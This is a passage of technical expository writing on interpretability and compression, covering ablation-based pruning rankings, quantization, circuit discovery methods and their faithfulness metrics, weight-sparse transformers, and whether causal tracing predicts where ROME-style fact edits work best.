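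Even when researchers measure effects by ablation, the result depends heavily on what they measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked the heads of small reasoning models by how much ablating each one raised the loss, first on the tokens of the final answer and then on the tokens of the reasoning before it. By the time the model gives its final answer, the reasoning has usually stated it, and the model only has to copy it. For most heads, ablation therefore has almost no measurable effect on the answer loss. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one head out of 336 accounted for 97% of the total answer-token score.

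Mishra then pruned each model until the reasoning-token ranking had roughly halved its accuracy. At that level of pruning, the answer-token ranking gave accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower still on the DeepSeek model and 32.2 points lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over five samples of calibration data. On two larger models, with three samples each, the results varied too much to show which ranking was better. Magnitude pruning left the DeepSeek model with about 1% accuracy, so the better ranking was clearly informative. But the two ablation-based rankings performed so differently that calling a ranking "causal" or "guided" doesn't help much in predicting how well it will work.

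Mishra also tried protecting the components that mattered specifically for reasoning, rather than those that mattered in general. This did worse at every budget, perhaps because reasoning relies on many general-purpose components.

Mishra's results also raise doubts about ranking neurons one at a time. Across 50 groups of 100 MLP neurons, ablating a whole group usually raised the loss on the reasoning tokens, but the summed effects of ablating each neuron alone predicted a fall for every group. The effects of single neurons were close to rounding error, and their rankings from two halves of the data barely agreed. Groups of about 100 were the smallest that gave reproducible rankings. Heads are large enough to measure individually, so this problem does not undermine their rankings.

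### Choosing layers and choosing parts within them

Ranking all of a model's components together determines both how many to remove from each layer and which ones. To test the choice of components separately, one can remove the same number from each layer but pick them at random within it.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues ran this control in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), on methods that prune an image classifier before training it. When they shuffled which weights a method removed within each layer, the trained network's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods' scores for individual weights therefore added nothing beyond a sensible choice of how many weights to remove from each layer. When networks were pruned after training, the choice of weights within a layer did matter.

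Eswar and colleagues ran a similar control on Llama-3.1-8B after training. Choosing rows by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98. Choosing the same number of rows per layer at random gave 1,301, and choosing rows completely at random gave 762,286. Measured in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the number of rows per layer accounts for about 70% of integrated gradients' improvement over completely random choice. LRP's choice of rows gave a perplexity of 830, which was worse than the 459 from shuffling that choice within layers. On this model, LRP's success is therefore evidence that it identified the layers that can spare rows, but not that it identified the right rows within them.

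Gupte and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, to decide how much of each layer to prune. They found that pruning the middle layers did the most damage to autoencoders trained on the original model. Allocating sparsity according to each layer's sensitivity then gave lower perplexity at the same average sparsity. This method does use interpretability to guide pruning, but it requires only a measure of each layer's sensitivity, not an explanation of what the layer does.

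In 2018 Deepak Mittal and colleagues removed 25% to 50% of the filters in image classifiers at random, retrained the networks and matched the best pruning criteria of the time. Retraining the surviving filters explains much of this result. The recent results for language models come from pruning without retraining, and there random pruning fails badly. It remains an essential control, but one would no longer expect it to outperform other methods.

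Dropping whole attention layers has held up better. A common method scores each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, then removes the layers that change their input least. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results with this approach. Removing eight of the 32 attention layers from Mistral 7B lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 53.4%. For a Llama model, removing attention layers lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 68.1%, while removing MLP layers lowered it to 61.9%. Computing the similarity score requires no knowledge of what attention does in those layers. A guided method that removes a quarter of a model's attention layers with no loss has therefore only matched this simple black-box method.

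### Quantization

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Three bits allow only eight values for a weight, so engineers often keep the most important weights at higher precision. Choosing those weights is a milder version of the pruning problem, since the other weights lose precision but stay in the model.

Seth and colleagues used nine of their rankings to decide which components to protect, and quantized the rest to 3-bit weights. Across two models, patch faithfulness had no significant correlation with accuracy retained (+0.23). Ablation faithfulness, which they measure by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, correlated with it at +0.73. They suggest that zeroing resembles the damage from quantization more closely than swapping activations does. With only nine rankings and several correlations to choose from, the link between ablation faithfulness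 and accuracy is a hypothesis to test on other models. Protecting the components that the circuits picked out did not do significantly worse than uniform precision, but this doesn't show that the circuits helped.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, had better results with a score that they adapted from circuit discovery. EAP compares activations on two prompts. They compare each original weight with its rounded value $Q(W_{ij})$, and then multiply by the weight's size to give

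$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\cdot\big|Q(W_{ij})-W_{ij}\big|$$

The method keeps the highest-scoring weights, typically about 0.35% of the total, at 16 bits. With most of its weights at 2 bits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.1% on GSM8K, compared with 20.1% under SliM-LLM, the strongest competitor, and 73.5% before quantization. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it scored 49.2%, compared with 34.8% under SliM-LLM and 66.5% before quantization. The method also beat SliM-LLM by 7.2 points on the humanities part of MMLU when both used general text to choose the weights.

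These are large gains over methods designed specifically for quantization, and the idea came from interpretability. But the first two factors in the formula are the Taylor score. Xiao and colleagues define a weight circuit as a set of weights associated with performance on a task, which doesn't require knowing what any of those weights do. Their result is a good argument that circuit research can produce useful engineering ideas. But a win for any other gradient method would be about equally strong evidence that anyone understands how Llama-3 solves mathematics problems.

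### What average accuracy hides

A network that loses half its weights may keep almost all of its accuracy even if those weights affected some of its predictions. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such effects in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed the smallest weights during training. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones.

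| Weights removed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30 | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50 | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70 | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90 | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell by less than one point, but 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some gained and others lost, and the typical loss was larger than the typical gain. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 would look significant by chance, so the 68 classes at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of an effect. Storing the weights in 16-bit format, which hardly affects accuracy, also changed the predictions for 2,019 images, so many of the changed predictions at 50% sparsity may be ordinary variation between sets of networks. The effects at 70% and 90% sparsity are much too large for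 either explanation.

The affected images were harder than average. Unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly, and people who inspected a sample found wrong labels, several objects or very similar classes more often than in other images. The removed weights therefore helped mainly with unusual or ambiguous images, which have little effect on average accuracy. It would be wrong to describe these weights as idle, even though pruning them on that basis seemed to succeed.

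Accuracy can also stay the same while other properties change. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested them on eight datasets. The models often stayed accurate, but their stated probabilities often became a worse guide to how likely they were to be right. Two standard tools for finding the words that influenced a prediction also became less reliable, sometimes with no change in accuracy.

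Some of the stable scores in Tropeano and colleagues' results were stable because the model was already doing no better than guessing. On a two-way test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, Llama-2 scored 49.4% before pruning and 49.1% with eight attention layers removed. On a similar test, removing one layer raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0%. The removal probably shifted the model's preference between the two answer words rather than eliminating mistaken beliefs about films. The same kind of shift could explain why accuracy on BoolQ after Taylor pruning was 102.7% of the unpruned model's.

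## Does the part that survives pruning show how the model works?

Researchers also prune models to explain how they work. They pick one behaviour to preserve, such as completing "Paris is located in" with "France", rather than trying to keep most of the model's abilities. They then remove every part of the model that this behaviour doesn't need. They hope the remainder will be small enough to understand and will show how the full model produces the behaviour.

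Ordinary pruning doesn't seem to make networks more readable. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, by repeatedly removing 20% of the remaining weights and retraining the network from an early point in its training. They called a unit interpretable if the image regions that activated it most overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with one concept, such as a colour or an object. Among the 2,048 units they examined, the number of interpretable ones hardly changed until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell along with accuracy. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about vision transformers pruned with Wanda.

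The pruned network was also an imperfect guide to the original. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. Someone who studied only the pruned network would have learned the original role of little more than half of the originally interpretable units. Retraining probably explains much of the change, and most methods for finding circuits avoid retraining by leaving the weights unchanged.

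### Cutting down to one behaviour

ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, treats a model as a graph. The heads and MLPs are nodes, and an edge is a connection from one node's output to a later node's input. For the Paris prompt, with "Rome is located in" as the contrasting prompt, it works as follows:

1. Start with the full model $G$, and let the circuit $H$ be all of it.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, taking each node's incoming edges one at a time.
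3. Cut an edge provisionally, so that the later node receives the value from the Rome prompt. This gives a smaller circuit, $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Make the cut permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

and restore the edge otherwise. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, averaged over the prompts. It is zero if they are identical. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10, ACDC makes a cut that raises it to 0.12 but not one that raises it to 0.20. Small losses can still accumulate, since a hundred cuts that each add 0.02 will add 2 in total.

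ACDC is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a cut. Suppose two heads can each supply "France" on their own. ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the second, because the first is gone. The order of testing therefore determines which head appears in the finished circuit. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order did affect their results.

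ACDC's best-known success is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC did badly on two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known because a program had compiled them into the weights. But it recovered both circuits perfectly when Conmy and colleagues replaced the cut activations with zeros instead of values from another prompt.

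The main alternative to greedy cutting is to learn a mask over all the components at once. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give each component $i$ a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activations on the two prompts:

$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent turns the dials to minimize

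$$(1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big) + \lambda\sum_i \mathcal{L}_0(m_i)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$, is the KL divergence from the full model. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ applies a penalty unless the right answer outscores the wrong one by a set margin, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ penalizes every dial that stays open. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the method rounds every dial to 0 or 1. It places dials on whole blocks, heads and individual neurons, and closing a block closes everything inside it.

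Researchers usually judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness. Seth and colleagues define this with the same kind of ratio as in activation patching:

$$F(C) = \frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{Rome}}}{d_{\text{Paris}} - d_{\text{Rome}}}$$

Here $d$ is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the value of $d$ on the Paris prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated. A circuit that recovers the full model's difference scores 1.

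A circuit can have a faithfulness score of 1 without matching the full model on any prompt if the score is computed from averages. Suppose the full model's difference is 4 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.

### The score depends on the ablation

The formula doesn't specify how to ablate, and the choice of method can change the score a lot. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested other researchers' published circuits with different ablation methods. For one of these circuits, according to a forum version of the paper, ablating the edges outside the circuit gave a very different score from ablating the nodes. The score dropped dramatically when the team also restricted the circuit to the token positions it specified, then rose dramatically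 when they ablated with average activations instead of activations from other prompts. Scores also varied a lot between individual inputs under every method.

Miller and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that "the ablation determines the task". Their example is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Anna and Tom went to a café, and Tom handed the menu to", the model should answer "Anna". Replacing the activity of components outside the circuit with their average over many such prompts preserves what the prompts have in common, including the information that a name comes next. A circuit tested this way only has to choose between the names. Setting those components to zero removes the shared information too, so the circuit must also work out that the answer is a name. The same circuit can therefore score differently under the two methods without either score being wrong.

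Seth and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they used a single algorithm, EAP-IG, to find circuits for two tasks in six models. Patch faithfulness, which uses activations from the contrasting prompt, was at least 0.91 in every case. Ablation faithfulness, which uses zeros, ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

Their most striking case is a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Its patch faithfulness was 0.85, but its ablation faithfulness was −2.61. With the rest of the model set to zero, the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests, more strongly than the full model does with harmless ones. A researcher who computed only patch faithfulness might well have reported finding the model's refusal mechanism.

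Even the size of a circuit depends on how the other components are ablated. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace each removed component with the constant that increases the loss least. This gave smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. A claim that a behaviour needs only 30 heads is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaced the other heads.

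### Models trained to have few connections

If circuits in ordinary models are too tangled to read, researchers can train models that are less tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each neuron a few connections and made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

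The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removed nodes from the model, froze those nodes at their average activity over the training data, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Circuits from the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models with the same training loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

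Gao and colleagues say that circuit size "is only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore checked by hand what the parts of three circuits do, spending about a day on each circuit. They had picked these three because they looked simple.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

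A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the average is higher inside a nested list. Another head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and later uses the name to look up the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partially interpretable.

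The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that such an account can be right. If the model relies on an average, a long list should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. The full, unpruned model made this mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment made a flat list look nested, as the account also predicted. Long lists caused the same mistake even in dense models of similar ability. A wrong account would have been unlikely to predict such specific errors on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. However, this is only one circuit, and the researchers had simplified it by hand, removing some components and rescaling others to compensate.

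The circuits do less well on causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input whenever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. Two values that supposedly mean the same thing are not always interchangeable, and replacing the "irrelevant" nodes with values from random training text does more harm than freezing them at their averages.

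A circuit found for one task is also weak evidence of what its parts do on other tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore looks for explanations of individual weights that hold over all the training data.

### Pruning can create a circuit

A mask over 1,000 components selects one of $2^{1000}$ possible subnetworks. Searching that many options is a kind of training, and it may produce a subnetwork that performs the task in a way the full model never did.

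In 2019, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues gave a large image classifier random weights and, without training those weights, learned which ones to keep. The surviving subnetwork was about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-34, a standard classifier with trained weights. The random network could not recognise photographs before it was pruned, so pruning created that ability rather than revealing how the network already worked. Finding a working circuit by pruning a trained model is therefore not enough to show that the model uses that circuit.

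The same worry applies to weight-sparse models. In the forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and tests whether their pruning method can produce spurious circuits. The method achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. On other tasks, attention patterns that mattered in the full model could be missing from the pruned one, and nodes could play different roles in the two. Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't just look for the smallest circuit that reaches a given level of performance, because this can produce misleading explanations. This criticism is weaker for the bracket circuit, because Gao's team tested the circuit's predictions on the unpruned model, but they ran no such test for most of the 20 tasks.

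Some methods make the problem worse by rewarding right answers. Haider and colleagues compared their circuits with those from Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, an earlier method that learns masks over both connections and weights. On IOI, the three methods' circuits had similar accuracy, and DiscoGP's chose the right name 93% of the time. But DiscoGP's output was much less like GPT-2's, with a KL divergence of 6.7, compared with 0.47 for Haider and colleagues' circuit and 0.17 for Edge Pruning's.

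Haider and colleagues suspect that replacing removed components' activations with zeros or averages makes such inventions more likely, so they use activations from a contrasting prompt instead. These push the model towards the wrong answer, which should make it harder for the mask to assemble a new solution from the remaining components. The argument is reasonable, but they don't test it by running their method on a random network. Their mask for GPT-2 also has 55,465 adjustable parameters, and they trained it on only 200 IOI prompts. It worked on 1,000 further prompts, but those were the same kinds of sentence.

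Gao and colleagues ran into the opposite problem with contrasting prompts. In their task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the circuit can omit the part that copies it. The researchers got good scores much more easily this way, but found the circuits unsatisfying when they inspected them. Contrasting prompts therefore risk leaving out machinery that the model uses, while the other method risks adding machinery that it doesn't.

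### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if pruning doesn't create the circuit it finds, there may be more than one circuit to find. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They found that multiple circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When several circuits have perfect faithfulness scores, those scores can't be used to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any of the circuits may be enough for predicting or controlling the network, but understanding how it works requires a further criterion.

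Seth and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a real language model. Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out much of GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit by hand in 2022, naming attention heads and describing their roles. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on the same task and counted how many of 15 heads from that circuit appeared among each algorithm's top 15 components.

| Algorithm | Patch faithfulness | Ablation faithfulness | Known heads in top 15 |
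|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

CD-T scored well on both kinds of faithfulness without ranking any of the known heads in its top 15. It appears at first to have found a different mechanism that explains the behaviour equally well.

The details make this result less striking. CD-T's top 15 components included all 12 of the model's MLPs, which left room for only three heads, and the list of known components contains only heads. Three heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include none of the known ones about 72% of the time. The faithfulness scores are also for a larger circuit than the top 15 components, and that circuit may well contain known heads that CD-T ranked lower. CD-T may not have been wrong to favour MLPs, since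 the IOI circuit that Haider and colleagues found in the same model keeps MLPs in six of the 12 layers. So the test shows that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee agreement about which components matter most, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has two separate IOI circuits. ACDC's poor result also has a mundane explanation, since Seth and colleagues had to force its set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

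*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes circuits small enough to test exhaustively. The method alternates between cutting weak edges and training a small add-on to the model so that the remaining edges reproduce the original output. On average, the resulting circuits had about an eighth as many edges as those EAP-IG found without training. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets, so a computer can check them all. For 11 of 19 small circuits, no smaller subset of the edges worked.

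A model can have more than one minimal circuit. If either of two heads can supply "France" alone, each is a minimal circuit. The training also changes the model, so a circuit found afterward may not exist in the original. Senthil Kumar checked this on IOI, where the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with roles that earlier researchers had documented. A circuit of matching accuracy in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of them without documented roles. Condensation seems to have kept part of the known mechanism, though Senthil Kumar doesn't claim that it reconstructs the whole.

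### Checks on the search

Haider and colleagues started their mask from five different random settings on Llama-3.2-1B and got nearly the same IOI circuit each time. Some of the surviving heads also had roles like those Kevin Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2, such as copying the right name to the output. The similar roles are better evidence for the circuit than the repetition, because five runs with the same objective, data and model can all be wrong in the same way. The runs also covered only one model and one task.

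Overlap can also be high simply because circuits are large. Seth and colleagues found IOI circuits in the same Llama model from three different samples of prompts and measured the overlap of each pair, meaning the components in both circuits as a share of those in either. The average was 0.83. But each circuit kept about 70% of the components, and two random sets of that size would already overlap by

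$$\frac{0.7^2}{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.54$$

Statistical tests can make such comparisons more systematic. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed tests for three properties a circuit should have: it preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is confined to it, and it has no unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from earlier research. Circuits deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

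The usual matched control, a random circuit of the same size, is too easy to beat. A search may try thousands of sets of heads and report the best, and even in pure noise the best of thousands will look better than a typical random set. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, deal with this by repeating the whole search on scrambled data. They showed Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the symbols B and C in different proportions and measured how the proportions shifted its preference between two arbitrary next words. Their method then looked for up to 12 heads responsible for the shift. For the control, they scrambled the labels that said which string in a pair had more Bs and ran the entire search again, 99 times. The real result beat every scrambled one, which gives a p-value of

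$$\frac{0+1}{99+1} = 0.01$$

This is strong evidence that the search found more than noise. The team could run this control for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the others didn't provide enough distinct prompts. They also say the result doesn't establish "mechanism uniqueness", so a different set of heads might have passed as well.

In the same study, Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only yes/no questions about symbols, then tested whether those heads mattered on a different task. They ablated the heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two statements had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports. The heads clearly matter beyond the symbol questions, but they might help the model say "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

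Testing on new inputs is especially important because a simplified model can match the original closely on familiar data and diverge elsewhere. Dan Friedman and colleagues showed this in 2023 with small transformers trained to match brackets and complete code. They compressed or clustered the models' internal representations, which isn't pruning but raises the same question. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data and less well on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting. Sometimes the original was right on the new inputs and the simplified version was wrong. In other cases the simplified version did better, which is also a failure if the purpose is to explain the original's mistakes.

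Drori found that pruned circuits also may not generalize like the full model. Senthil Kumar's results are more encouraging. In 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible, the condensed circuits predicted the original model's errors better than ordinary circuits with the same number of edges did.

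## Does knowing where something is stored show where to edit it?

The circuit left after pruning is a hypothesis about which parts of a model a behaviour needs. Editing facts is a good way to test such hypotheses because researchers can estimate which layer supplies a fact, edit the model at several layers, and check whether edits work best at the estimated layer. When researchers did this for individual facts, the estimate was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

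### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing estimates where a model holds the information it needs to complete a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it together with the editing method ROME. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses noise in place of a second prompt. Random noise in the embedding of "Paris" hides which city the prompt is about, so the probability of "France" collapses. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores the activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$ from the normal run at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. For a subject $s$ (Paris), a relation $r$ (is located in) and the true answer $o$ (France), it is

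$$p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},\,r,\,v_{(t,\ell)}) \;-\; p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},\,r)$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

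They designed ROME to test this account. It treats an MLP's output matrix $W_2$ as a memory in which neuron activity for "Paris" (the key) retrieves a vector of facts about Paris (the value). To move Paris to Italy, it works as follows:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the MLP's neuron activity at the last token of "Paris" over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Italy" when the MLP outputs it. A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model completes "Paris is a".
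3. Add the rank-one matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_*-W_2k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*-W_2k_*$, so the new matrix maps the key exactly to the desired value. The matrix $C$ describes which directions are common in the MLP's activity on Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that they had built for the purpose. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

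| Method | Prefers the new answer (%) | Same, for rephrased prompts (%) | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons (described below) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. When Meng and colleagues tried it at every layer and token position, it worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18, close to where tracing effects had peaked. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

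The argument is reasonable, but ROME's second step uses gradient descent, which may find a value that works even if this MLP did not originally supply "France".

### Tracing and editing the same facts

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. Causal tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

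Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}})-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Each edit is scored by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieves, so raising "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 50%. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. It should have been positive if edits worked best where the model stores the fact.

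They also tried to predict the rewrite score statistically. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Knowing where tracing placed a fact therefore added 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer.

These figures exaggerate the contrast a little. Scores were nearly perfect at every layer except the last, which left hardly any variation for tracing to explain, and the layer number probably explained so much mainly because it identified the one bad layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for rephrased prompts and for similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with a different localization method.

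They considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit. Replacing a fact is quite unlike causal tracing, which restores a true answer, so they tried four other tasks:

- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when "Paris" was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "France".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "France".
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of "France" when "Paris" is noisy, which is the closest match to causal tracing.

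They ran these tasks and the original one with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. Across all of them, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link was for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even there, ignoring tracing and always editing a layer in the early-to-middle range would have worked better.

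Causal tracing helped identify which token to edit at, though not which layer. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token.

Several 2026 papers revisit the question with other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded. Three localization methods agreed on Dream, so a faulty tracing method probably doesn't explain the low correlation.

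*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on most measures than editing the last three layers. That is a weak comparison, though, because the last layer was the only place where ROME did badly in GPT-J.

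These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues if tracing can identify a good default range of layers but not the best layer for a particular fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that tracing can identify the best layer. For the Eiffel Tower's location, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. Someone who wanted to edit only one layer would have to choose among these three.

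### How an edit can work in the wrong place

A network of two matrices shows why success may say nothing about location. It computes $W_2W_1x$, and both matrices are the identity, so every input comes out unchanged. An editor wants the input $(1,0)$ to give $(0,1)$ instead, and uses the rank-one change

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

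The matrix $I+\Delta$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves $(0,1)$ alone. The editor can add $\Delta$ to either matrix, because

$$(I+\Delta)\,I = I\,(I+\Delta)$$

The two edited networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could reveal which matrix the editor changed, let alone which one held the original fact.

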